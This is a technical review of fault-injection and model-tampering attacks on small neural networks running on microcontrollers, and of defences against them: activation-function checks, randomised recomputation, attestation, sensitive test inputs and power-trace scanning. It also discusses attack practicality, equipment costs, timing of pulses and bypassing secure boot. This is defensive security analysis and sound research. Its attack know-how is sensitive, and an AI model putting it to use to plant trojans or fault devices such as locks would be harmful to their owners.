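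A device can check the main network's output against a smaller second network instead of running the main network twice. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, one such method, DeepDyve, detects 75 to 99 per cent of faults and adds 6 to 37 per cent to the running time. It relies on the two networks disagreeing when the main one is wrong, and both have to fit in flash.

Gaine and colleagues warn that repeating every small step of an inference could be too slow because the code contains many loops. They consider control-flow integrity more promising. This method checks that the program follows a permitted path, so it can detect many skips and unintended jumps. But Ahmadi and colleagues note that it can miss faults that corrupt data without changing the path, and jumps to a place where the program was allowed to go.

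### Checking the final scores

Lee and colleagues protect softmax with two low-overhead checks. The program confirms that each loop has run once for every class, and that the scores add up to one.

Adding up the scores would not catch the fault in the softmax example above, because the faulty scores of 1, 0 and 0 also add up to one. For the second check, Lee and colleagues therefore compute the powers again when dividing by the total. The faulty total of 7.4 then gives scores of 1, 20.1 and 0.4, which add up to 21.5, and the program stops. For a two-class network, they apply the inverse of the sigmoid to the output and check that this gives back the original input.

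In 10,000 attacks on the digit classifier, the checks detected 9,256 faults. In the other 744 attacks, the network classified 719 images correctly and 25 wrongly. This 3.4 per cent error rate is slightly below the model's normal 4.1 per cent, so the attack probably caused none of those errors. On the two-class network, the check detected every injected fault.

Both functions took nearly 90 per cent longer, but they account for so little of an inference that the total time barely changes. A device that uses Google's 8-bit scores would need to allow for rounding, because those scores only roughly add up to one.

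These checks work only if the numbers entering the last function are correct. They would not detect a corrupted bias in an earlier layer, which produces wrong scores that still add up to one. They would also miss Hommes and colleagues' trojan, because it changes the numbers before softmax receives them and softmax then works normally. The checks also fail if the attacker can use a second fault to skip them.

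### Checking the activation functions

Ahmadi and colleagues' method, MAED, is a defence against the faults in *DeepLaser*. For the sigmoid, it uses the fact that a correct output y satisfies

y/(1 − y) = eˣ

For an input of 2, the correct output is 0.881, and the ratio 0.881/0.119 is about 7.4, which matches e². If the chip skips the minus sign, the output is 0.119 and the ratio becomes 0.119/0.881, or about 0.135. MAED raises an alarm if the ratio differs from e raised to the input by more than a small allowance for rounding. It uses a similar formula for tanh.

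For ReLU, MAED runs the function on both x and −x. Unless x is zero, one result should be positive and the other zero, so their sum should not be zero. If x is 5 and a fault forces the output to zero, both results are zero and the check detects the fault. If x is −5 and a fault makes ReLU return −5 instead of zero, the results are −5 and 5, which add up to zero, so the check detects this fault too. If a fault changes an output from 5 to 7, the sum is still not zero and the check misses it.

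On the 8-bit ATmega328P, MAED added 0.132 per cent to the clock cycles for sigmoid and 0.0052 per cent for tanh, but 100 per cent for ReLU, because ReLU has to run twice. The claim of less than 1 per cent overhead therefore does not cover ReLU, the function that many small networks use most.

The overheads are also low partly because the unprotected code was slow. The unprotected sigmoid test took 0.62 seconds on this chip, so an extra 0.8 milliseconds was a tiny fraction of the running time. When Ahmadi and colleagues built MAED into a small model on a laptop with a graphics card, it increased inference time by 56 per cent with sigmoid, 52 per cent with tanh and 11 per cent with ReLU.

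The detection rates come from simulations rather than laser attacks on a protected chip. MAED detected 92 to 99.9 per cent of faults in sigmoid and tanh, depending on the kind and number of errors. Many of the faults it missed had little effect on the output. The method assumes that the input x is correct when the function starts, so it would miss errors that a corrupted weight or bias had already introduced into the sum. Ahmadi and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence for the weights.

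### Recomputing with random numbers

If a calculation is repeated exactly, an attacker may be able to repeat the fault. Randomised recomputation avoids this by doing the calculation with different numbers each time. The idea comes from cryptography, where *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) uses it against both faults and attackers who learn secrets from a chip's power consumption.

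To multiply 50 by 63, the device first picks a random number, say 7. It computes 57 × 63 = 3,591 and subtracts 7 × 63 = 441, which leaves 3,150. It then repeats the calculation with another random number, say 20, and gets 70 × 63 − 20 × 63 = 4,410 − 1,260 = 3,150. The two results agree, so the device accepts the answer.

If an attacker uses the same fault to turn the first product into zero in both calculations, the results are −441 and −1,260, which disagree. With plain repetition, both results would have been zero, and the device would have accepted them.

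Hommes and colleagues applied the method to the copying of input pixels, which had been their easiest target for electromagnetic pulses. In 500 trials, the check raised an alarm 107 times (21.4 per cent) and no single fault succeeded, so the true success rate for that fault is probably below about 0.6 per cent. Without the protection, 34.3 per cent of attempts had succeeded. All of the pulses came at the same moment in the program, so the test is weaker evidence about faults at other moments.

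The defence relies on a fault affecting at most one of the two calculations and leaving the comparison alone. Two faults can defeat it, either by giving both calculations the same wrong result or by corrupting one and skipping the comparison. Hommes and colleagues could not test this because their equipment took too long to recover between pulses, but they note that a commercial pulse generator is fast enough. In a simulation of the multiplication step, there were eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to get past the check. Adding more calculations would force the attacker to inject more faults, but it would also slow the computation further.

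Protecting the main multiplication instruction replaces one instruction with ten and needs twice as many registers. Arithmetic takes nearly all of the two-word detector's running time, so protecting all of it could increase that time from 48.9 milliseconds to about half a second. A maker might accept that delay for a lock. It might instead protect only the input and the final scores, but a fault in an unprotected convolution could then still activate a trojan.

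### Sensors in the chip

Hardware can also detect the disturbance itself, whatever the program is doing. In *Coil-Based Detection and Concurrent Error Correction Against EMFI*, Uhle, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a cryptographic test chip with small coils that sense electromagnetic pulses. The coils detected attacks effectively and added little overhead to the chip.

The same chip had extra circuits to correct errors during the computation, but they made it more susceptible to electromagnetic faults. This result concerns redundant hardware in a cryptographic chip, so it doesn't show that repeating a neural network's computation in software would make it more susceptible to faults. It is still a good reason to test a protected device with real electromagnetic pulses, which nobody has yet done for MAED.

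## Detecting that a deployed model has been changed

The surest way to detect a change to a deployed model is to compare its bytes on the device with the maker's original. The maker can usually arrange this, but a customer whose device locks its memory can't. That customer may see only the model's outputs, or the power the chip draws while computing them. Checks exist for each case, but their results are less certain when the checker can see less.

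### Hashes

The checker can compare hashes, as secure boot does, so it needs only a 32-byte reference value (for a 256-bit hash) instead of a second copy of a 300 KB network. But the hash has to cover everything that affects the answer. If it covers only the weights, an adversary can still change the biases, the list of operations or the code that makes the final decision.

It also matters who calculates the hash. A checker who reads the flash directly through a debug port sees its actual contents, but makers often close that port. If the checker asks the device's own software for the hash, an adversary who controls that software can return the hash of the original model. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) raises this objection about companies that run other people's models in the cloud. A dishonest company could keep the customer's original, produce it whenever the customer asks, and run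 a different model.

### Attestation

Attestation is meant to solve this problem. It lets a device prove to another party, the verifier, what software or model it holds. The verifier might be the maker, or a customer who knows what the memory should contain. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, describe the usual exchange:

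1. The verifier sends the device a new number, called a challenge.
2. A trusted part of the device computes a code from the challenge, the contents of program memory and a secret key.
3. The device sends the code back.
4. The verifier checks the code against the contents it expects.

The challenge stops an adversary from replaying an old answer. Altered software that keeps a copy of the original still can't compute the right answer unless it can read the key. One design, VRASED, keeps the key and the measuring code in read-only memory and adds a small circuit that resets the chip if other software tries to read the key or interrupt the measurement.

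Ordinary microcontrollers don't have that circuit. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues accept that the smallest chips can't support such checks unless their makers modify the hardware, though the changes are small.

Measuring the memory also takes time. VRASED needed about one second to measure 8 KB on a simple chip running at 8 MHz. The time grows in proportion to the memory, so a 300 KB person detector would take about 38 seconds at that rate, or less on a faster chip.

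Attestation requires the verifier to have a correct reference value. Like a signature, it therefore can't reveal a trojan that was already in the maker's original model, or check weights that the device trains itself.

### Changes between checks

An attestation result describes the memory only at the moment of measurement. A burglar could install a trojaned model in a lock on Friday evening, use it over the weekend and restore the original before the check on Monday morning. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Secure boot has the same weakness between restarts.

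*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, 2020) proposes a remedy called RATA. A small extra circuit detects writes to program memory and keeps a record that software can't alter. In the simpler version, the record is the time of the latest change, but few cheap chips have a reliable clock. The other version records one of the verifier's challenges instead. At each check, the circuit replaces the record with the new challenge only if something has written to the memory since the previous check.

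In the burglar's case, the record would contain Monday's challenge, although the maker had sent no update for months. The verifier would know that someone had changed the memory since the last check, even though its contents were correct again. RATA also makes most checks faster, because once the verifier knows the contents, the device only has to prove that the record hasn't changed. This took about 50 milliseconds on the 8 MHz chip instead of a second.

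A similar gap can occur between checks on different devices. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) points out that a verifier usually checks the devices on a network at different times. If one sensor passes at noon and another at 12:05, the verifier may conclude that both are sound even if someone changed the first in between. More frequent checks shorten the gap, but they take time from the device's work and drain its battery.

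Like a checksum, RATA would miss a laser fault that changes a weight only as the processor reads it.

### Proving that an answer came from the right model

Attestation shows that the right model is in memory, but not that a particular answer came from it. Malware on a camera could leave the network untouched and send its own "no person" result.

A proof of execution closes this gap. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe APEX, in which a circuit sets a flag only if a chosen piece of code has run from start to finish without interruption and nothing has altered the code or its output since. The device then attests to the flag, the code and the output together. Like VRASED, APEX needs extra hardware.

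Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, applied the idea to neural networks on a microcontroller that anyone can buy. The chip has a Cortex-M33 processor and TrustZone-M, with its secure and normal worlds. Running the whole network in the secure world was not possible, because the model took up 76 KB and the board reserved only 64 KB of working memory for that world. It would also have added a great deal of code to the part of the chip that everything else relies on. The researchers instead ran the network in normal memory, which the secure world locks against other software:

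1. The maker installs the model and the code that runs it, and stores their hash in the secure world.
2. At the start of a session, the secure world recalculates the hash. If it is correct, the secure world locks the memory.
3. For each inference, the secure world switches off interrupts, so that no other software can cut in. The code reads the sensor and runs the network to the end.
4. The secure world signs the answer, together with the identity of the code and model and a counter that prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
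5. The recipient checks the signature with the device's public key. This doesn't require the original input, so a camera can keep its pictures private.

This took 1,523 lines of code in the secure world, compared with 34,865 if the secure world had also contained the network software. Those 1,523 lines stay the same whichever network the maker installs, so experts could examine them once and reuse them.

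An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds with the protection, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07 per cent) longer than without it. Kiri and colleagues exclude the signature, which took another 230 milliseconds, because the system they compared with would also have to sign its answers. Compared with a device that has neither the protection nor signing, each answer takes about 20 per cent longer. Signing takes the same time whatever the model, so the percentage increase would be much larger for a fast network. The two-word detector from the opening example, for instance, needs only 48.9 milliseconds per inference, though on a different chip.

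Switching off interrupts also left this device unable to respond to a button or an incoming message for more than a second. Kiri and colleagues suggest a way to allow interrupts but have not built it.

The researchers tried one attack of each kind the design was meant to stop, such as writing to the locked memory or replaying an old request, and the device blocked them all. They excluded fault injection, side channels (such as leaks through power use), invasive changes to the hardware and attacks that only stop the device from working. A fault injected during inference could therefore produce a wrong answer with a valid signature. The design also assumes that the model's provider is honest, so it doesn't help a customer who suspects the vendor.

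### Watermarks that break

If the checker can't measure the memory, the model's owner can prepare the model or some test inputs in advance.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner builds into a model, usually to prove that a stolen copy is theirs. A watermark used this way has to survive if the thief retrains the model, but a fragile watermark should break as soon as anyone changes the weights. *DeepAuth*, for example, embeds a different fragile signature in each protected model.

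Paul and Zuzak classify fragile watermarks as requiring full access to the model's parameters. A checker with that access could instead compare hashes, which would detect any change without altering the model first.

### Test inputs that react to small changes

A customer who sees only the model's answers is unlikely to detect a trojan by sending ordinary inputs and comparing the answers with those of the original, because a trojan leaves most ordinary answers unchanged and the customer doesn't know the trigger. Zecheng He and colleagues therefore proposed sensitive samples, inputs that the owner designs so that even a small change in the weights is likely to change the answer.

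Suppose a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the w's are weights and the x's are values from the previous layer. If someone raises w₁ by 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × x₁. The change makes no difference if x₁ is 0, but it adds 0.05 if x₁ is 5. For a whole network, He and colleagues define the sensitivity of an input as

S = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ/∂W‖²

Here fᵢ is the output for class i, and W stands for the weights under test. Each term measures how strongly one output responds to small changes in W. The owner starts with an ordinary picture and alters it step by step to increase S while keeping it close to the original.

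One such picture may not be enough. When a neuron outputs zero, changing the weights that multiply that output doesn't affect the model's answer, as with x₁ = 0 above. He and colleagues therefore generate many sensitive samples and select a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. The owner records the original model's answers to these samples, and the customer later checks whether the deployed model gives the same answers.

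The researchers tested the method on a trojaned face-recognition network, a traffic-sign network that someone had poisoned in two ways, a compressed model and a small network with arbitrary changes. It detected more than 99 per cent of the changes with fewer than ten inputs, even when the checker saw only the winning class. Fewer than three inputs were enough if the checker also saw the scores or the runners-up. (Paul and Zuzak describe sensitive samples as requiring a view of values inside the network, but this version did not.)

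The researchers designed these test inputs to be sensitive to the last layer because every attack they knew of in 2018 changed it. Later attacks, such as those on biases in early layers, can leave the last layer unchanged.

*AID* (2021) takes a related approach with edge-points, inputs close to the boundary between two classes. If the original model gives an input scores of 0.50 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", a tiny change in the weights may make "dog" win, but an ordinary picture with scores of 0.98 and 0.01 would still be classified as a cat. The method detected eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, with no false alarms, using at most four edge-points and only the model's winning class for each.

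Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, which compared five methods of this type on 270 altered models, including trojaned, bit-flipped and compressed ones. The altered models gave sensitive samples a different label in 13.0 per cent of cases, compared with 7.1 per cent for ordinary inputs. If each sensitive sample had an independent 13 per cent chance of revealing a change, ten would reveal it about 75 per cent of the time, well short of 99 per cent. The best of the five methods reached 49.4 per cent per input. They also found that test inputs of this kind can be told apart from ordinary ones, which makes them less reliable against a dishonest operator.

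None of these tests ran on a microcontroller. The owner of a TinyML model would have to make the test inputs from the converted 8-bit version, because inputs made from the original may detect quantisation itself as a change. Scores in Google's 8-bit format also come in steps of 1/256, so rounding would hide the smallest differences. A device that shows only its decision, such as a lock that opens or stays shut, would give its user even less information.

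Designing the inputs requires the original weights, so the customer also depends on an owner who may refuse to help.

### Listening to the power supply

Half of the defences in Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review of on-device models protect the vendor's intellectual property, whereas Michscan is meant for customers who may not trust the vendor.

The method works because a chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes. A changed weight therefore changes the power use, but usually by less than the noise in a single recording. Paul and Zuzak could see no difference between one recording, or trace, from a clean network and one from a poisoned copy. The difference became visible when they averaged 150 traces from each, but collecting that many would be too slow for a routine check. Michscan needs fewer traces because it filters out most of the noise.

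The user prepares a reference before deployment, while the model is known or assumed to be clean:

1. The user picks any input and runs the model on it 500 times, recording the power use each time.
2. A filter keeps only a narrow range of frequencies in which the power use follows the computation. This removes the chip's constant power draw and much of the noise.
3. The user picks one filtered trace at random as the template and calculates how closely each of the other 499 matches it. The measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for traces of exactly the same shape and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 499 results show how much a clean device normally varies.

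After deployment, the user repeats the measurement from time to time:

4. The user gives the model the same input again, records a few new traces, filters them and correlates each with the template.
5. A Mann-Whitney test compares the new correlations with the 499 old ones. If the difference would be very unlikely for an unchanged model, Michscan raises an alarm.

The Mann-Whitney test sorts all the values and uses only their ranks, so it doesn't matter what shape their distribution has. It calculates

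U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R

where n₁ is the number of new values, n₂ the number of old ones and R the sum of the new values' ranks. With five new values there are 5 × 499 = 2,495 pairs of one new and one old value, and U is the number of pairs in which the old value is higher. For an unchanged model, U should be around half of that, or 1,247.5. If all five new values are lower than every old one, their ranks are 1 to 5, R is 15 and U is 2,495.

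The test turns U into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. Paul and Zuzak set the alarm threshold at 10⁻⁵.

### The test on a Cortex-M4

Paul and Zuzak ran four small networks on a Cortex-M4. One recognised spoken words, one detected people and two classified small pictures. For each network they made 300 altered versions:

- 100 had a trojan, which required retraining the whole network.
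- 100 had a final layer that the researchers had retrained on randomly labelled data.
- 100 had four changed parameters in the final layer, chosen by the Bit-Flip Attack.

They also tested each clean network 100 times. Adding up the four networks gives the number of alarms out of 400 for each kind of model, when Michscan measured only the final layer:

| Model | 3 new traces | 5 new traces | 10 new traces |
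|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 282 | 400 | 400 |
| Poisoned | 219 | 400 | 400 |
| Bit flips | 67 | 400 | 400 |
| Clean (false alarms) | 205 | 0 | 0 |

Michscan classified every model correctly with five or ten traces, but with three it detected only 568 of the 1,200 altered models and wrongly flagged more than half of the clean ones.

In another test, the researchers changed the whole second convolutional layer of a digit classifier, one of its parameters, or a single bit. With five traces, Michscan detected all 300 changes, whether it measured that layer or any later one. The single-bit result is striking because flipping a low bit barely changes a weight. The test suggests that measuring only the final layer is often enough, which keeps the recordings short.

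### Checking the statistics

There are two common ways to calculate the p-value, and with five traces only one of them can raise an alarm.

The exact method counts the possible orderings. Five new values can occupy about 2.66 × 10¹¹ different sets of ranks among 504 values. The two most extreme sets place the new values all at the bottom or all at the top, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/(2.66 × 10¹¹), or about 7.5 × 10⁻¹², far below the threshold.

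The other method approximates the distribution of U with a bell curve. Its standard deviation here is

√(5 × 499 × 505 / 12) ≈ 324

so the most extreme result lies 1,247.5/324 ≈ 3.85 standard deviations from the middle. That corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, which is above the threshold. With this method, five traces could never raise an alarm, however badly someone had damaged the model. Paul and Zuzak's results with five traces are possible only with the exact calculation. Anyone who copies the method should check which one their software uses, because some packages switch to the approximation when a sample is large. With ten traces, the approximation can go down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so either method would work.

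The paper also gives the threshold as both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ per cent, which is 10⁻⁷. The exact test can reach either with five traces, but 10⁻⁵ corresponds to one false alarm in every 100,000 checks and 10⁻⁷ to one in every ten million.

With three traces, clean models failed the test 205 times in 400, three times as often as models with flipped bits. Paul and Zuzak attribute the poor results to the small sample, since the usual advice is to have at least five values. A small sample makes it easier to miss a change, but the false alarms are harder to explain. If the test's assumptions hold, a clean model should fail at most about once in 100,000 checks, however many traces the user takes.

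One possible cause is that traces taken in quick succession share the same temperature and supply voltage, while the test assumes they are independent. But that should also have caused false alarms with five and ten traces, and there were none. The paper doesn't establish the cause, so the perfect scores need to be replicated independently.

Even taken at face value, 800 clean tests without a false alarm can't confirm a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, because they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. At that upper rate, a device that checks itself every hour would raise about 30 false alarms a year.

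### What Michscan would miss

Paul and Zuzak flipped bits in software and then loaded the altered model onto the chip. The experiment therefore shows that Michscan can detect a lasting change to the stored model, whatever caused it, but not that it can detect a fault as it happens. If a glitch corrupts one inference and leaves the weights intact, the next periodic check measures an unaltered model. To detect the glitch, the user would have to be recording during the corrupted inference, and that inference would have to use the fixed test input.

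Because Michscan tests the model with one fixed input, it can also miss a lasting change. If someone alters an early weight that affects only neurons with zero output for that input, the final layer receives the same values as before. He et al. chose several inputs to avoid this problem.

Some of the test conditions would be hard for a customer to reproduce. The researchers had the chip send a signal before and after each layer to line up the traces, and a customer can't add these signals if the firmware is locked. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the right section of the trace by its pattern instead, but did not test this. The customer also has to give the model exactly the same numbers each time. Pointing a camera at the same photograph wouldn't do that, because the light and sensor noise would differ.

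Every device needs its own reference, because two chips of the same type don't use power in exactly the same way. A company with 100 sensors would have to record 50,000 traces before installing them, and again after each legitimate update to the model. The filter also depends on the equipment. Paul and Zuzak's later work on deceptive inputs, *AdvScan*, used the same type of chip but found the useful signal at a frequency more than 100 times higher.

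Temperature and ageing can also shift a chip's power use, and Michscan can't distinguish this from tampering. *AdvScan* has the same weakness and recommends recording the reference again periodically. Before doing this with Michscan, the user would need another way to check that the model was still clean.

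## How practical the attacks are outside the laboratory

Attackers would find many laboratory results hard to reproduce on a device in use. Researchers have repeatedly made small networks fail on a workbench, but someone attacking an installed door lock would lack much of the help those researchers had.

### From simulations to products

Much of the evidence comes from simulations, such as Rakin and colleagues' bit flips and Vuillod and colleagues' attack on federated learning. These show how much harm an error would do, but not whether anyone could cause it in a chip. Dumont and colleagues noted in 2021 that one early proposal for fault attacks on neural networks included no test on real equipment.

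Physical experiments mostly use development boards, which chip makers sell to engineers for trying out a chip. Hommes and colleagues classify 12 of the 17 earlier physical attacks as attacks on microcontrollers, four as attacks on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and one as an attack on a commercial product, Intel's USB accelerator. The microcontroller count is slightly too high because it includes Breier and colleagues' comparison of number formats, which damaged a separate memory chip. None of the 17 attacks targeted a finished lock, wearable or medical device.

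Kučerák and colleagues attacked the same USB accelerator more thoroughly. They left Intel's firmware unchanged but removed the casing and added a fan, because the fault rate varied as the chip heated up. ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), a conference abstract, describes faults in another commercially available AI chip. The chip reported objects that weren't there and missed real ones, with high confidence, but otherwise worked normally. The abstract doesn't name the chip, and Intel's accelerator is far larger than a microcontroller, so neither result shows how practical these attacks are against TinyML devices.

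### The help that experimenters had

A timing signal helped the laboratory attacks most. Slooff et al. and Hommes et al. both changed the program so that the chip signalled when the targeted computation was starting. Slooff et al. acknowledge that an unmodified device wouldn't allow such precise timing. A real attacker would have to time the attack from some other event, such as a message the device sends.

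An attacker might instead time the fault by measuring the chip's own emissions. Hommes and colleagues assume this is possible, and the ICMC abstract reports that electromagnetic measurements did reveal the phases of an inference. Kučerák and colleagues had no precise timing signal. The timing of their pulses was uncertain by milliseconds, too much to target a particular layer, but at the best spots the pulses still ruined the model in up to 31 per cent of attempts. Poor timing is therefore a much bigger problem for an attacker who needs one particular answer than for one who only wants to break the model.

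Many experimenters also knew the weights. Hommes and colleagues assume an adversary who knows all of them, while Slooff and colleagues assume one who knows the program but not its learned values. An attacker could steal this information from a device that lets outsiders read its flash. But a device so poorly protected may also let outsiders write to its flash, in which case the attacker would not need to inject faults.

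Both teams also assume that the attacker can practise on an identical chip. This is easy for a consumer product, since anyone can buy a second one, but that one may be locked. Hommes and colleagues practised with a debugger, using it to stop the processor and inspect its memory, which a closed debug port would prevent. An attacker could practise on an open development board with the same chip, but would still need the product's program, because the attack depends on exactly how the maker implemented the network.

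Practice also takes many attempts. Slooff and colleagues made nearly 476,000 on their small neural network. A computer supplied the inputs through a cable, and the program had extra functions for setting the learned values directly. An attacker at a lock has to present every input to a camera or microphone and wait for a restart whenever a glitch crashes the chip.

Finally, the tasks in the microcontroller experiments were simple. They used handwritten digits, tiny pictures of clothing or objects, and a grid of 16 squares. These tasks are fine for studying how an error spreads through a network, but a product may behave differently. A lock with a camera, for example, might open only if several frames in a row give the same answer, so a single brief fault would not open it.

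### What the equipment costs

Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, collected equipment costs from published attacks, mostly on cryptography. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", give newer estimates based on retail prices and published experiments. All figures are in US dollars:

| Method | Breier and Hou | Liu and colleagues | What the attacker has to reach |
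|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | From about 30 | 50 to 600 | The chip's power supply line |
| Clock glitch | Under 130 | 50 to 600 | An external clock signal |
| Electromagnetic pulse | From 10; about 30,000 for a full set-up | 4,000 to over 10,000 | A spot close to the chip |
| Laser | Under 500 if self-built; about 100,000 for a full set-up | 500 to over 50,000 | The bare silicon |

Cost estimates for fault-injection equipment are rough. Breier and Hou give the price of a full laser set-up as about $100,000 in one passage and below $50,000 in another. Liu and colleagues call lasers the most expensive method, although the cheapest laser they list costs an eighth as much as their cheapest electromagnetic equipment. The ranges are wide partly because a cheap device may be enough to cause some fault, but hitting the same spot at the same moment every time also requires positioning and measuring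 equipment.

Still, both papers contradict Huckelberry and colleagues, who wrote that fault injection requires "nation-state level tooling". Breier and Hou describe methods that cost millions, such as focused X-rays, but consider them out of reach for anyone attacking ordinary connected devices.

An attacker's access to the device can matter more than the price of the equipment. Clock glitches don't work on chips that generate their own clock signal, as many microcontrollers can. Voltage glitches require a connection to the power supply. Laser attacks require opening the package and sometimes thinning the silicon, which can destroy the chip. Breier and Hou think this often makes lasers impractical outside a laboratory. Electromagnetic pulses don't require this preparation, so they best suit an attacker who has only a few minutes with a device.

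### What the skill costs

In their review, Liu and colleagues also give typical success rates per attempt: 1.4 per cent for clock and voltage glitches, about 2 per cent for electromagnetic pulses and about 100 per cent for lasers. Each figure comes from a single source, so the figures are a poor guide to which method works best. Liu and colleagues also mention clock glitches that worked every time, and Hommes and colleagues' voltage glitches rarely failed inside the network.

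Liu and colleagues themselves warn against judging an attack by its success rate. The average time to a success is more useful:

T = 1/(p × r)

The average time to a successful attack is T = 1/(pr), where p is the chance of success per attempt and r is the number of attempts per minute. Hommes and colleagues' hardest target on the digit network had a success rate of 13 per cent. If a lock ran its network every five seconds, r would be 12 and T about 38 seconds, provided the attacker could time the pulses as well as the researchers did. The visit to the lock could therefore be short, with most of the work done beforehand.

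A public contest run by Raspberry Pi gives some idea of how much work it takes to attack a microcontroller. Contestants had to defeat the security of the company's RP2350, a microcontroller with built-in defences against fault injection. According to heise online's *Raspberry Pi RP2350*, four winners received $20,000 each, and every successful attack required physical access. Some of the winners describe their attacks in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues), a paper written with one of the organisers. Raspberry Pi's post announcing the results, *Security through transparency*, quotes one winner who called the work "a multi-month project" with many dead ends.

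By contrast, Thomas Roth, whose company helped to run the contest, said in Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack* that fault injection is now available to "essentially anyone with some basic skill". Both accounts are plausible, because a beginner can probably disturb an unprotected chip with a cheap kit, while finding a new way past a chip's defences takes an expert months. The contest was about the chip's secure boot and stored secrets, so it isn't direct evidence of how hard it is to control a neural network's answer.

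### Why replacing the model is usually easier

Replacing an unprotected model takes far less. As described earlier, an open debug port or an update system that accepts unsigned files is enough.

To replace the model, the attacker has to understand the firmware and supply a working substitute, but does not need split-second timing. The attacker can test the new model beforehand, choose exactly which mistakes it makes, and leave it running. A fault during inference changes only one answer, so the attacker has to return and inject another fault to change the next.

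Fault injection makes more sense when the device is properly locked or when the attacker must not leave altered bytes behind. Even then, an attacker with the skill to disturb one convolution at the right moment would often gain more by disturbing the secure boot signature check, because getting past it allows them to install a different model permanently.

### What the severity scores measure

Huckelberry and colleagues' severity scores, mentioned earlier, put these attacks in a similar order, with backdoors lowest. The scores follow a fixed formula. For attacks like these, which require no login and no action by the user, it adds two numbers and rounds the total up to one decimal place:

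ease = 8.22 × access × complexity × 0.85 × 0.85

harm = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Access is 0.62 for an attacker on the same local network and 0.2 for one who has to touch the device. Complexity is 0.77 if the attack is simple and 0.44 if it is difficult. C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if the attack does serious harm to it and 0 if it does none. Huckelberry and colleagues' choices work out as follows:

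| Attack | Access | Difficult? | Serious harm to | Ease | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Local network | Yes | C, I and A | 1.62 | 5.87 | 7.5 |
| Overwriting flash | Physical | No | I and A | 0.91 | 5.18 | 6.1 |
| Fault injection | Physical | Yes | I and A | 0.52 | 5.18 | 5.7 |
| Backdoor | Physical | Yes | I | 0.52 | 3.60 | 4.2 |

(The same paper also gives 7.5 for tampering with messages on their way to or from a device, but its inputs for that attack produce 6.8.)

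In the scoring formula, overwriting flash and fault injection differ only in difficulty, which changes the score by 0.4 points. The formula has just two levels of difficulty, so the score doesn't reflect how much harder it is to spend months with a pulse generator than to plug in a cable.

The backdoor scores 1.5 points less than fault injection only because it doesn't stop the device from working. For a lock or a heart monitor, this ranking seems backwards, since wrong answers are harder to notice than a device that has stopped working.

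Scoring backdoors as physical attacks is also odd. According to Huckelberry and colleagues' table of what attackers need, a backdoor requires access to the training data and the training process, and someone with that access may never touch the device. If a backdoored model reaches the maker over the internet, the access value becomes 0.85, which alone raises the score from 4.2 to 5.9, above the score for fault injection.

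The scores also do not depend on what the device controls. A backdoor gets 4.2 whether the model opens a front door or makes a toy blink. This is partly because FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the scoring system, intends these base scores to be the same for every user and provides separate adjustments for a user's own situation. The backdoor's score rises to 6.0 if the user rates integrity as highly important, as the owner of a lock would, and falls to 2.4 if the user rates it as unimportant, as for the toy.

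FIRST's *User Guide* to CVSS version 3.1 warns against using the scores alone to assess risk. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, adds that users also have to consider how exposed they are and who might attack them. Version 4 covers slightly more of what matters for TinyML. It rates harm to other systems separately, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes an optional rating for safety.

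### Attacks in the field

Liu and colleagues list real hacks that used fault injection, on targets including a smart meter, a satellite internet terminal, a games console, car control units and cryptocurrency hardware wallets. None of these hacks targeted a neural network. Hommes and colleagues list attacks on neural networks, but all of them were research experiments. Neither list contains a confirmed attack on a neural network in real use on a microcontroller, though neither paper set out to search incident reports.

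The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because small devices keep few records. Huckelberry and colleagues doubt that TinyML devices can spare the resources to watch for suspicious queries, and the same limits would apply to logging crashes or strange answers. When Kučerák and colleagues ruined a model with pulses, the accelerator's software reported no error and kept returning answers.

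Models also make mistakes without being attacked. The standard TinyML person detector is wrong about 14 per cent of the time, so an owner who notices a mistake has little reason to suspect an attack. Manufacturers who sell in the EU have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but only the ones they know about. Few researchers are looking for attacks either. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on TinyML from 2015 to 2023 and only nine on its security.

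If victims recognised one attack in 100, and one in ten of those became public, each attack would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public. After 1,000 attacks, there would still be a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the public had heard of none. Both rates are invented, but they don't seem far-fetched for a cheap sensor.

### Unlikely, or cheap to repeat

Fault attacks on deployed models will probably stay rare, because simpler attacks take less preparation than one that needs a pulse generator. A burglar can break a window, a driver can try to fool a parking sensor with a sticker, and a saboteur can look for a device with an open debug port. Most TinyML devices also protect nothing valuable enough to justify months of expert work.

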